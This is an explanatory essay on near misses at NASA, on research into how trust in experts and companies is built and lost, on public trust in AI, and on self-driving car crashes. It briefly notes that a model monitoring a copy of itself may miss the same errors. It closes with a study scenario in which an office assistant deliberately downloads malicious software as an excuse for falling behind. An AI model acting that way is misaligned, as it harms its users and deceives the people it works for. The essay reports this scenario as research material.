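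Hindsight makes this story look simpler than it was. Rae and Alexander warn that beliefs that seem unreasonable to investigators were probably rational for people who didn't know what was coming. Challenger is famous because the fault NASA tolerated was fatal. To judge how dangerous it is to tolerate faults in general, one would also have to count the faults engineers accepted that never hurt anyone.

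The loss of a second shuttle makes it harder to treat NASA's decision about the O-rings as a single unlucky choice. Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, after insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. According to Hayadan's *What your company can learn from NASA tragedies*, foam had come loose in this way on at least seven earlier launches, and luck had prevented a disaster each time. Gas attacked the O-rings, while the foam damaged a heat shield, but in both cases NASA had seen the fault several times and kept flying.

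The business professor Peter Madsen has measured how often NASA recognized its near misses. Hayadan notes that Columbia flew when the reported rate was among the lowest. A low rate could mean that little was going wrong or that people had stopped reporting problems, but the repeated foam losses make the second explanation more plausible. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that Madsen found recognition rose when leaders put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency and when they stressed the project's importance.

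### Judging the manager who got lucky

An experiment can test whether people judge the same decisions differently when they turn out badly, which NASA's history can't show. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked participants, including students and NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and significantly lower after a failure.

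Dillon and Tinsley count an escape as a near miss only if chance helped to avert failure. Anyone judging the quality of the decisions should therefore have rated the lucky and unlucky managers similarly. The participants instead rated the lucky manager higher because of the result, even though they included NASA personnel, who had more reason than most to avoid this mistake. An organization that judges managers this way gives them little reason to investigate a narrow escape.

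A second set of studies tested whether near misses change what people do next. In one, Dillon and Tinsley had two groups operate a simulated rover. Both groups got the same data about failures, but one also got a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often.

This could be reasonable if the extra paragraph had persuaded them that failure was less likely. Dillon and Tinsley considered that explanation and concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability. They speculate that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from following rules. If so, a manager could quote the correct risk and still act as though it were smaller. However, people who have just read failure data may repeat the number when asked even if they no longer believe it, which would weaken the finding.

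In later experiments on hurricanes, reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), Dillon and Tinsley found that people who heard about a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than people who heard nothing. Their general appetite for risk had not changed, but they felt more optimistic, which explained at least part of the difference.

### "It didn't happen" or "it almost happened"

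The same near miss can also make people more careful, depending on how they interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) compared near misses that people saw as disasters that did not occur with those they saw as disasters that almost happened. The first interpretation led people to underestimate the danger and take fewer precautions. The second counteracted this effect and led them to take more. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different levels of expertise.

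In *Close encounters*, Robin Dillon calls the first kind of near miss "resilient", because the system seems to have withstood the threat, and the second kind "vulnerable". Plous's two groups focused on a similar pair, the safeguards and the breakdown, but here the researchers could choose which one to emphasize. The descriptions sometimes differed in more than wording. Dillon explains that a vulnerable near miss highlights the harm that nearly occurred, which adds information. A homeowner who hears that the last storm did damage nearby has learned something about storms, and is right to take more care than one who hears only that the house survived.

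Emphasizing vulnerability may only cancel the false comfort that a near miss gives. According to AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, a column for industrial safety professionals, the research shows that people who hear about a "vulnerable" near miss, one that almost became a disaster, are about as likely to take precautions as people who hear of no near miss. An official who publicizes a narrow escape as a warning could therefore leave the audience no more cautious than before, or less cautious if people notice mainly that nothing happened.

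Real behaviour may also be less sensitive to near misses than these experiments suggest. Dillon describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of South Carolina residents in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed the state and Hurricane Fran followed. Having evacuated needlessly for Bertha played only a minor role in people's decisions about whether to evacuate for Fran.

*Lessons learned in blood* (Tinsley, 2023) attributes some of the failure to learn from near misses to dysfunctional leadership and much of the rest to basic psychology. But the near misses in the experiments are lucky by definition, so anyone who takes comfort from them is making a mistake. People at NASA had to work out whether a near miss was lucky, because outside the laboratory a contained fault may be a sign that the safeguards are good.

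### When a run of contained faults is good evidence

The AIHA column grants that people who don't know how often a given kind of fault leads to an accident can rationally gain confidence from a long record of harmless ones, since each suggests that accidents are rare. Safety professionals believe they already know the rate, so to them more faults mean that an accident is more likely.

For example, an engineer might think it equally likely that a safety barrier is weak, failing one time in five, or strong, failing one time in a thousand. A weak barrier would stop ten faults in a row about 11% of the time, and a strong one 99% of the time. After ten contained faults, the engineer should lower the estimated chance that the barrier is weak from 50% to about 10%. Dismissing the ten contained faults as luck would be as much a mistake as the opposite error at NASA.

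The calculation assumes that each fault is a new test of the barrier, under conditions like those it will face next. This was not true of the O-rings. Rubber becomes less springy as it cools, and flight 51-C had launched at 53°F, while the temperature at Challenger's last launch was about 36°F. Successes in warmer weather were weak evidence about how the O-rings would perform in the cold. In the example, if the ten faults were so mild that even a weak barrier would have stopped them all, the engineer's estimate should stay at 50%.

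Backups need the same scrutiny, because a single cause can disable both a part and its backup. If two seals each fail independently one time in a hundred, both will fail together one time in 10,000. But if a cold snap occurs on one launch in 200 and disables both seals half the time, they will fail together on at least one launch in 400, on average. On most launches, the second seal would still appear to be excellent protection. An AI developer that uses one copy of a model to monitor another could have the same problem, because both copies may miss the same errors.

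Engineers can also rely more on a margin when they understand what uses it up. Feynman was willing to rely on the main engines' history for this reason. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half and three in the second. In between, engineers had investigated the faults on special test rigs and apparently fixed many of them. Feynman still allowed for at least one surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. This is much more cautious than the managers' figure, although it draws on the same history.

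The cracked turbine blades were harder to judge. Officials argued that cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them before a blade broke, so the cracks would be a maintenance problem and not a danger in flight. Feynman accepted that this might be true. The evidence was that three engines had run for a long time with cracked blades, and no blade had broken. But even if a blade broke in one out of five such runs, three safe runs in a row would still happen about half the time.

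Nuclear regulators developed a more systematic method, precursor analysis, which *Precursor Analysis for Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling* considers for an industry with few large spills to learn from. For each fault, analysts estimate how likely it was to cause an accident, given the safeguards that remained. If an operator has ten contained faults that each had a 1-in-20 chance of causing an accident, the expected number of accidents is 0.5, even though the operator had a 60% chance of having none. Analysts thus count the remaining safeguards as evidence of safety, but not the luck that kept a fault from becoming an accident. The method's weak point is the estimate for each fault. A NASA analyst who believed in the safety factor of three would have rated the burned O-rings as nearly harmless.

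## Company, university and government scientists: who is believed about risk

People outside NASA could not easily have checked that analyst's figure, so they would have had to decide whether to believe it. Most people who hear about a technological risk are in the same position. Psychologists have studied this decision since the 1950s. In a typical experiment, they invent a news item or a research project, vary what happened or who was involved, and measure how much people trust the managers or scientists responsible. Most of this work concerns nuclear plants and food, but a few recent studies cover AI.

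### Does bad news count for more?

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that trust takes a long time to build but that a single mistake can destroy it. The evidence came from an experiment in which about a hundred people read 45 invented news items about the managers of a nuclear plant and rated how much each item would raise or lower their trust in the managers. Some of the news was good, such as careful record-keeping, and some was bad, such as poor record-keeping.

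Slovic reported only how often people chose the most extreme answers. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, describe a reanalysis that averaged all the answers and still found the asymmetry. On a scale from −7 to 7, bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points on average, while good news raised it by 3.07. Falsified records did the most damage, while a serious accident that the plant had controlled, the kind of event Plous described to his readers, was among the least damaging items. Perhaps it reassured some people and alarmed others, as such events did in his experiments.

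People can reasonably lose trust faster than they gain it, because trustworthy managers almost never falsify records, while untrustworthy ones often keep good records. Suppose 1% of trustworthy managers and 10% of untrustworthy ones falsify records, while 95% of trustworthy managers and 80% of untrustworthy ones pass a check of their record-keeping. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the managers are trustworthy should lower that estimate to 9% on hearing that they falsified records, but raise it only to 54% on hearing that they passed the check. Slovic made the related point that bad events tend to be specific incidents, such as accidents and lies, while good ones are indistinct. For example, it is hard to count the positive events in a day of safe operation.

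Eiser and White doubt that people abandon trust after one mistake, because if they did, no trust would be left by now. They cite evidence that trust in public institutions fell steeply between the 1950s and the 1970s, then levelled out.

### What people believed beforehand

Many people in these experiments already disliked nuclear power, so bad news about a plant also fitted what they believed. The asymmetry might therefore be a case of biased assimilation. To find out, researchers needed to test products that people liked.

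White, Pahl and colleagues (2003), in *Trust in Risky Messages*, studied trust in messages about food additives. In their first experiment, 235 people generally trusted warnings more than reassurances, but only those who already had a negative attitude distrusted the reassurances. The second experiment, with 252 people, included messages about a vitamin, an additive that people viewed favourably. Participants had more confidence in messages that matched their attitudes, and good news changed their view of the risk more than bad news did.

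White and Eiser found a similar reversal. They told people about the same twelve events, six good and six bad, but set them in either the nuclear or the pharmaceutical industry. Bad news affected trust in the nuclear industry more than good news did, and the opposite was true for the better-liked pharmaceutical industry.

Some of the asymmetry remained. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified (GM) food. Those with clear views for or against it interpreted events to suit those views, but people in the middle still reacted more to bad news than to good. Conchie and Burns (2008), in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, surveyed 393 student nurses about risks at work, and their results also fitted Slovic's claim.

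Prior attitudes may thus explain most of the asymmetry among people who have taken a side, while bad news may have an extra effect on those who have not. According to Eiser and White, an earlier study of nuclear managers found that good news raised trust most among people who already trusted them, so the people a distrusted industry most needs to win over are the least likely to respond to it.

Eiser could look for these effects outside the laboratory because he and two colleagues had surveyed people's attitudes to nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl disaster. When they surveyed the same people again afterwards, opposition had grown, both to an existing plant about 16 km away and to new plants. The shift was modest, and people's earlier attitudes still strongly predicted their later ones. That correlation does not show that anyone resisted the evidence, because it would also appear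 if everyone's attitudes had shifted by the same amount.

### Which mistakes people forgive

People's reactions also depend on whether the news describes a single event or a general policy. In a small experiment, White and Eiser had participants rate news about a nuclear plant on a scale from −3 to 3. A good event raised trust by 0.83 points and a bad one lowered it by 1.55. Good and bad policies had almost equal effects, raising trust by 1.69 points and lowering it by 1.68. A policy covers many future cases, so it is better evidence of how managers will behave than one good deed, provided people believe the managers will follow it.

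Another of their experiments compared managers who missed a real danger with managers who raised a false alarm, and varied whether they were open about it or kept quiet. Participants lost the most trust in managers who missed a danger and hid it. They were much more forgiving of managers who admitted to ignoring signs of corrosion that led to a toxic leak. Managers who shut down the plant and warned residents over what proved to be a faulty warning system gained trust, and gained more than managers who were open about a real danger. Overall, participants did not rate correct judgments significantly better than incorrect ones.

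People may reward a false alarm, even though it is a mistake, because it is evidence about motive as well as competence. Managers who put profit first would be reluctant to shut down a plant without being sure of the danger. Eiser and White tested only single mistakes, and they expect people to lose patience with repeated false alarms.

If people judge AI companies in the same way, a company could gain trust by publicizing an alarming test result that later proved unfounded. It would then have a reason to publicize alarming results whether or not they were sound, and readers who realized this should find those results less convincing.

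### Competence and motive

Researchers have linked trust in experts to more than a dozen qualities, including fairness, consistency and sympathy. Eiser and White reduce them to knowledge, concern for the public, and honesty. The first is about competence, and the other two are mostly about motive. They say people generally see both doctors and industry representatives as knowledgeable, but tend to think only doctors act in the public interest and speak openly.

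In two postal surveys about the risks of mobile phones and of building on formerly developed land, respondents gave scientists and medics high trust ratings and gave businesses and national government lower ones. They also rated friends and family highly, even though respondents to the phone survey thought they knew more about the risks than their peers did. Eiser and White suspect that people were answering the easier question of whether they trust their friends in general.

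Surveys like these cannot isolate the effect of an employer, because company and university scientists may differ in other ways. In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) told people about a proposed research project and randomly chose its partners from the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a federal health agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning organization, with 15 possible combinations. In one experiment, 526 people judged a project on whether small amounts of trans fats in food are harmful. In another, 627 people judged a project on the possible health benefits of new GM grains.

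Participants rated how fairly they expected the partners to conduct the research, including whether they would hide unwelcome findings or slant the work in industry's favour. These are some of the average ratings on the seven-point scale:

| Partners in the project | Transfats | GM grains |
|---|---|---|
| Kellogg's alone | 3.64 | 3.95 |
| Government agency alone | 4.91 | 4.97 |
| Purdue University alone | 5.17 | 5.05 |
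| Union of Concerned Scientists alone | 5.42 | 5.12 |
| All four | 4.56 | 4.80 |

Across all the combinations, including Kellogg's lowered the fairness rating by 0.92 points for transfats and 0.73 for GM grains. Including the Union of Concerned Scientists raised it by 0.41 and 0.27. Adding the university or the government agency made no statistically significant difference, so a company could not count on a respected university to remove suspicion. A similar company may have lowered the ratings more than Kellogg's did, since Besley and colleagues chose Kellogg's partly because students in a preliminary study preferred it to similar companies.

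People who expected less fairness were also less willing to base their diet on the results and less likely to want the government to pay attention to them. Once the researchers took fairness into account, Kellogg's presence had no further detectable effect on either response. They caution that the analysis cannot prove that judgments of fairness came first.

In a third experiment, 222 people explained their opinions of the transfats project in their own words. When Kellogg's was a partner, 77% of the answers included a negative comment, compared with 28% when it was not. The main complaint was that the company had a financial interest in the outcome. One participant wrote that the results would be "completely invalid in my eyes", which amounts to treating them as no evidence either way. Most people were less absolute, and 54% of the answers about partnerships with Kellogg's included something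 positive.

The participants in these experiments saw no findings, so they had little to judge by except the partners' names. People may respond differently when they need what the company makes. *Ethical implications of neurotechnology in industry-academia partnerships* reports interviews with patients and research participants about such collaborations on medical devices, and 15 of the 16 interviews were positive. Many interviewees pointed out that universities lack the money to bring a treatment to market, but they still wanted someone to manage the risk of bias. Besley and colleagues also note that financial conflicts do not seem to make people much less likely to enrol in clinical trials, although people say these conflicts worry them.

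### When the conclusion decides who is an expert

An expert's employer can affect what people think of the research, but people can also judge experts by their conclusions. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman (2011) showed about 1,500 American adults descriptions of fictional scientists with doctorates and posts at leading universities. Each participant read a book excerpt that presented a risk as high or low. The topics were climate change, nuclear waste and carrying concealed handguns.

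People were more likely to accept the author as an expert when the conclusion suited their values, even though the credentials stayed the same. On climate change, people who favoured equality and community tended to recognize the scientist who called the risk high as an expert, while those who favoured hierarchy and individualism tended to recognize the one who called it low. Kahan and his co-authors call this cultural cognition. It helps explain how opposing groups can both sincerely believe that most experts agree with them, because each group more readily accepts people who share its view as experts.

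Judging an expert by their conclusion can be reasonable. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a hazard is serious and thinks there is a 70% chance that a certain scientist is reliable. Reliable scientists are right nine times in ten, and unreliable ones half the time. The reader should lower the 70% estimate to 55% if the scientist calls the hazard minor, and raise it to 78% if the scientist calls it serious.

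But the reader should also change their mind about the hazard. Hearing that it is minor should lower their confidence that it is serious from 80% to 53%. If they mark the scientist down to 55% for disagreeing and then use this lower figure to weigh the same statement, they mistakenly count the disagreement twice and remain 61% sure. So a partisan who thinks less of an expert for disagreeing may be reasoning well, as long as the expert's statement still has its full effect on the partisan's opinion.

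*Communicating about the risks and benefits of genetically modified foods* (2003) reports an experiment in which information hardly changed people's attitudes to GM food. The perceived qualities of the information's source, including how trustworthy it seemed, contributed very little to the changes that did occur. The researchers concluded that people's attitudes to GM food determined how much they trusted the source and what they thought of its motives. If this is common, a survey showing that worried people distrust company scientists does not establish that distrust made them worried.

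### Whom people trust about AI

According to ScienceBlog's *Americans trust AI scientists less than climate experts*, Dror Walter, Yotam Ophir and colleagues at the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025 about their views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. AI scientists received the lowest ratings on nearly every measure, which included credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to society. Unintended consequences were among the biggest concerns, and Walter suggests in *AI perceived more negatively than climate science or science in general* (2025) that this unease calls for open, continuing assessment of whether regulation works.

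The study also found that opinions of AI science were less politicized than opinions of climate science. Cultural cognition may therefore be weaker in the AI debate, because people cannot as easily tell which conclusion their side favors.

In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. Similar shares of Democrats (49%) and Republicans (47%) considered AI mostly or very risky for society, but the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Many respondents had no strong view of AI. Half expected it to be "somewhat beneficial" for society, and 37% called it "somewhat risky". If Poortinga and Pidgeon's result for GM food applies here, bad news should have the largest extra effect on these people.

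Eom and colleagues also grouped respondents by their general attitude to science, including whether they trusted it as a source of knowledge and thought scientists should have a say in public decisions. Among those with the most favourable attitude, 37% expected AI to be mostly or very beneficial for society, compared with 18% of those with the least favourable. Part of this gap is expected, because the measure itself included confidence that science and technology benefit society. The most favourable group was nearly as worried about risk as the least favourable, at 48% compared with 53%.

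Slightly more respondents supported industry funding for AI research (52%) than federal funding (46.5%). This is compatible with the suspicion of Kellogg's, since someone can be happy for a company to pay for research and still doubt what the company reports. Some may also have been less willing to support federal funding because it comes from taxpayers.

Many Americans are suspicious of AI companies' motives when the companies propose rules for themselves. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June poll of 1,690 adults, 43% thought the regulations AI companies had proposed were designed mainly to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were meant mainly to protect the public, 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% were unsure. The question was about motive, so the answers don't show whether people expected the rules to work. A rule that helps established companies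 by keeping out competitors could still make AI safer.

When Verasight asked people whom they would trust more to determine whether a model was safe, 30% chose the US government and 14% chose the model's developer, Anthropic. The other 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation. A much larger share, 89%, favoured an independent review of the most powerful systems before their release.

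People's trust in companies and government is also linked to the policies they support. *Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which is representative of the American public. People who trusted AI companies were less inclined to support restrictions such as slowing development or banning advanced AI, while those who trusted the government were more inclined to support them. The direction of cause is uncertain, since people may oppose restrictions because they trust the companies, or trust the companies because they like AI. Levi and Holder found a similar link between trust in officials and support for nuclear power, with the same uncertainty about cause.

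An experiment can help settle this by varying the source at random. In April 2026, Zhang showed 635 Chinese adults an invented social media post describing an AI risk (*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). The post was attributed to scientists, a government, an AI company, traditional media, popular science commentators or an AI system, and the risk was either visible or invisible. Participants had to look at the post for 40 seconds. They rated its credibility and reported their trust in AI and in science before and after reading it.

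These measurements make it possible to test whether a warning from a company changes people's trust differently from one from a scientist. But every post described a risk, so the experiment cannot show how people react when a company says its product is safe.

### When to discount a paid expert

An employer can change how strongly an expert's statement counts as evidence about risk. It may pressure the expert to be reassuring, but it may also give the expert access to evidence that outsiders never see.

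In a hypothetical example, three experts either reassure the public about an AI system or warn against it. An outsider with limited access reassures 70% of the time if the system is safe and 40% if it is dangerous. A moderately biased company expert, who knows the system well, reassures 95% of the time if it is safe and 50% if it is dangerous. For a strongly biased company expert, the figures are 95% and 90%. The table shows how a reader who starts with a 30% estimate of danger should revise it after hearing from each expert.

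| Expert | Estimate of danger after reassurance | Estimate of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with limited access | 20% | 46% |
| Moderately biased company expert | 18% | 81% |
| Strongly biased company expert | 29% | 46% |

The moderately biased expert's reassurance is worth slightly more than the outsider's, because better access makes up for the bias. The strongly biased expert's reassurance is almost worthless, but even this expert's warning is worth as much as the outsider's, because someone under pressure to reassure is unlikely to warn without a good reason. A reader who distrusts every company statement equally will therefore give the warnings too little weight, unless the company gains from issuing them.

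The numbers are invented, and we can't estimate the real ones just from knowing who pays an expert. It would be more useful to know how often the company has published unwelcome results, and whether its scientists can publish them without permission.

Agreement among company experts also deserves less weight than their number suggests. Freudenburg (1992), in *Nothing Recedes Like Success*, thought that most risk assessors were ethical professionals who often tried to err on the side of caution, but that they left out factors such as how an organization's vigilance fades over the years. Ten honest scientists who share an employer may all overlook the same thing, so their ten reassurances might be worth little more than one. Government scientists can also overlook the same things as each other, so their agreement may deserve less weight too.

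Ignoring everyone with a connection to industry would mean losing valuable research and expertise. Besley and colleagues report that private industry now funds about two-thirds of American research and development, and they argue that refusing all of its money would prevent much sound and important work. In AI, the people who know the most about unreleased systems mostly work for the companies that build them. Outside reviewers need those companies to give them access, so they are industry-affiliated too. Dismissing all of these experts would leave only people who had never examined the systems. Similarly, dismissing everyone at NASA would have meant discarding the Marshall engineers' cautious estimate of engine failure along with the managers' optimistic one.

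Paying for independent research is an alternative, but the people who control the money may not see the need for it. Freudenburg gives the example of Nevada, which was supposed to run its own studies of a proposed nuclear waste site. Congress halved the state's agreed funding for fiscal year 1989, then cut the remainder by roughly 90% for the following year. One argument for the cuts was that the Department of Energy's own research was already of the highest possible quality. The Secretary of Energy later announced that the department's research from this period was so deficient that the programme essentially had to be "started over".

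## Self-driving car crashes: how one failure changes opinion of a whole technology

In most of the experiments on trust, psychologists used made-up news. Self-driving cars offer a real case, because the American motoring organization AAA polled drivers about them only three months before one killed a pedestrian.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee at the wheel to take over if necessary. Federal investigators found that its sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside marked crossings. The company had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during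 self-driving, and the employee had been watching a television show on a phone.

### Fear before and after Tempe

AAA regularly asks American drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. In early 2017, 78% said they would be, according to *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (Gajanan, 2017). *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reported that the share fell to 63% in December 2017, then rose to 73% in April 2018, the month after the crash. The rise was largest among millennials, from 49% to 64%, according to The Drive's *Most Americans Still Don’t Trust Self-Driving Cars, AAA Says*.

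The rise in fear thus reversed two-thirds of the 15-point fall during 2017. The Tempe crash may not be the only cause, because a driver also died in March in a Tesla using its "Autopilot" driver-assistance system, and Transport Topics' *Fear of Autonomous Vehicles Rises After High-Profile Roadway Deaths* attributes the change to both deaths. The 2017 fall is also a reason for caution about the poll, since no event of similar prominence explains it.

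AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey* reported 71% in March 2019, so the increase lasted at least about a year. Later figures come from the car news sites Teslarati and InsideEVs.

| When AAA asked | Drivers afraid to ride | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | Gajanan |
| December 2017 | 63% | Korosec |
| April 2018, after the Tempe crash | 73% | Korosec |
| Early 2019 | 71% | AASHTO Journal |
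| 2021 | 54% | Teslarati |
| 2022 | 55% | Teslarati |
| Early 2023 | 68% | Teslarati |
| Early 2024, after the Cruise crash | 66% | Teslarati |
| 2025 | 61% | InsideEVs |

The polls can't establish when the effect of Tempe wore off, or whether it had by 2021, because the older and newer figures are hard to compare. In April 2018, 20% of drivers said they trusted self-driving cars and 73% were afraid, according to CBS News' *Distrust In Self-Driving Cars On The Rise After Crashes, AAA Says*. That leaves only 7% who were neither, whereas 26% said they were unsure in 2025. AAA had also switched from telephone interviews to a standing panel of respondents. Some people who would once have told an interviewer they were afraid may now choose "unsure".

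Many people who feared self-driving cars still expected them to become common. In the 2019 poll, only 19% would have been comfortable putting their children or other family members in one, but 55% thought most cars would be able to drive themselves by 2029 (Insurance Journal, 2019).

### Cruise: the crash and the disclosure

The next famous crash raised doubts about a company's honesty as well as its software. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision and steered the car towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

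A human driver had caused the first collision, and perhaps nobody could have avoided the second, but the dragging was clearly a failure of Cruise's software. Every Cruise taxi ran that software, so the company recalled all 950 of its cars to change it.

Cruise and California's Department of Motor Vehicles disagreed about what the company had disclosed the next day. The department said Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, leaving out the dragging. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. Three weeks after the crash, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the safety of the cars and misrepresentation by the company. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had tried to play the full video to officials, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm did not find that they had set out to deceive. But Cruise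 later admitted, in a settlement with federal prosecutors, to filing a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The dragging revealed one flaw, which engineers could correct, but the incomplete disclosure cast doubt on everything else Cruise had reported about its safety, including the evidence that it had corrected the flaw. Someone who forgave the crash could still reasonably refuse to ride in a Cruise taxi. Eiser and White's participants made a similar distinction, losing the most trust in managers who missed a danger and hid it.

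Polls did not show a loss of trust after the Cruise crash, although AAA's director of automotive engineering had said after Tempe that "any incident involving an autonomous vehicle is likely to shake consumer trust". Fear rose by 13 points between AAA's 2022 and 2023 polls, but AAA published the 2023 figure in March, seven months before the crash. The next poll was two points lower. An annual index by the market research firm JD Power, which measures how comfortable people are with fully automated vehicles, rose by two points in 2024, to 39 out of 100, according to Autobody News' *Consumer Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Low*. JD Power surveyed 3,000 vehicle owners that August, according to MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics' *Mobility Confidence Index Study*. This was ten months after the crash, so a brief drop in confidence could already have ended. People may also have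 blamed only Cruise, or have already been so worried that one more crash made no difference.

### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

Robotaxis have since become common in some cities, but national opinion has hardly changed. The JD Power index was still at 39 in June 2026, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Trust of Autonomous Cars Not Automatic* (2026). AAA's figures improved slightly in 2025, when 13% of drivers said they would trust a self-driving car, up from 9% the year before, and the share who were afraid fell from 66% to 61%. Chance might explain the fall in fear, since the poll had 888 respondents and a margin of error of 4.4 points, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Survey*. In May 2026, YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) found that 61% of Americans thought they would be safer in a car driven by an average person, and 11% in a driverless car.

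The Pew Research Center found that more than nine in ten Americans have never ridden in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Even in Los Angeles County, where Waymo runs a large service, only 5% of 1,280 residents surveyed had recently used a driverless taxi (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026). Most people are therefore judging the cars by news and hearsay.

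People who see the cars regularly are less wary. A JD Power study found that 34% of people who lived in cities with robotaxis but had never ridden in one were confident in the technology, compared with 20% of the general population without such experience. Seeing uneventful trips may reassure people, though companies may also have started in places where people already liked new technology. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that more people were considering using Waymo even as their impression of the company declined.

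The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity founded by AAA, surveyed about 2,000 people a year on several kinds of automation. Its report, *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), shows that trust in self-driving cars and comfort with robotaxis fell over the period. But trust rose in systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises, and people became more comfortable with fully automated trains. The researchers suggest that news of robotaxis passing stopped school buses and driving through police scenes may have hurt trust in driverless cars. If so, the damage did not spread to all automated transport. Supervised systems such as Autopilot have also had well-publicized fatal crashes, but many people now use such systems every day.

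The survey also included 316 drivers who answered at both the start and the end of the period. Of those who had first preferred a car that could drive itself anywhere, 57% later chose less automation. Of those who had first wanted no automation, 49% later chose more. These drivers moved towards the middle, unlike Plous's participants, who moved towards the extremes. Some of this shift towards the middle was unavoidable, because someone who starts at the end of a scale can move in only one direction.

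### Who gets the blame for the same crash

Experimenters test whether people judge machines more harshly than human drivers by describing the same crash and changing only who was driving. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) describes a study by Hong in which 248 people read about accidents that the victim either survived or died in. Participants consistently blamed the self-driving car more than the human driver, and blame increased with the severity of the accident.

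Other experiments point the opposite way. In one by Stuart and Kneer, 513 people read about decisions that put others at risk, and when harm resulted they blamed an AI less than a person or a corporation. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) cites two studies in which people considered it more permissible for an automated vehicle to harm pedestrians than for an ordinary driver. The studies asked different questions, which may explain some of the conflict. Someone could hold a car responsible for a death because nobody else was driving, and still think the car had done nothing forbidden. Researchers have not established that people judge automated drivers more harshly than human ones.

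Blaming a self-driving car for one crash is different from expecting the next one to crash. Because a machine has no intent to harm, a person may both forgive it and expect every similar machine to repeat the mistake.

### How distrust spreads from one system to others

Spillover means blaming or distrusting a whole class of systems for what one member did. Longoni and her co-authors studied one form, which they call algorithmic transference, in which people apply information about one algorithm's failure to another algorithm. They ran 13 experiments with 3,724 people, mostly about government services. In the first, 205 people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care had been cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half read that a person had. The first group then rated how likely another algorithm was to miscalculate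 in Kentucky, and the second group rated how likely another person was to do so. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

The difference was a modest 0.36 standard deviations, and it ranged from 0.34 to 0.65 across the experiments. Expertise did little to reduce it. The difference was almost as large among 202 people who worked or had trained in computing and other high-tech fields. In another experiment, people who scored well on a quiz about AI generalized as much as those who scored badly.

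Longoni and colleagues argue that readers classify a failed system as an algorithm and, because they think algorithms are much alike, treat its failure as information about the others. They see people as more varied, so they infer less about other officials from one bad official. In an experiment, 502 participants rated algorithms as more alike than people (5.60 versus 4.46), and this difference statistically accounted for about 70% of the gap in expected failures.

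The researchers then told some participants that different contractors had built the states' algorithms, so the algorithms had little in common. Expected failure fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a human official, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. This is good evidence that perceived similarity matters, though the expected answer was almost obvious from the instructions. In another experiment, the gap disappeared when a person would make the final decision with the algorithm's help.

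After reading about an algorithm's failure, people may also become less willing to use services that rely on algorithms. In three experiments, some participants read about an algorithm's failure and rated how likely they were to apply for a public service that used one. Others read about a human failure and rated a service run by a person. The first group said they were less likely to apply, by 0.5 to 1.0 points on a seven-point scale. These were stated intentions, and people who urgently need benefits may apply regardless.

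Manoli and colleagues tested whether one assistant's wrongdoing affects how people judge others of its kind in the same way an error does. Participants read about an office assistant who either followed normal procedure or deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind at work. They then rated, again from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to act immorally.

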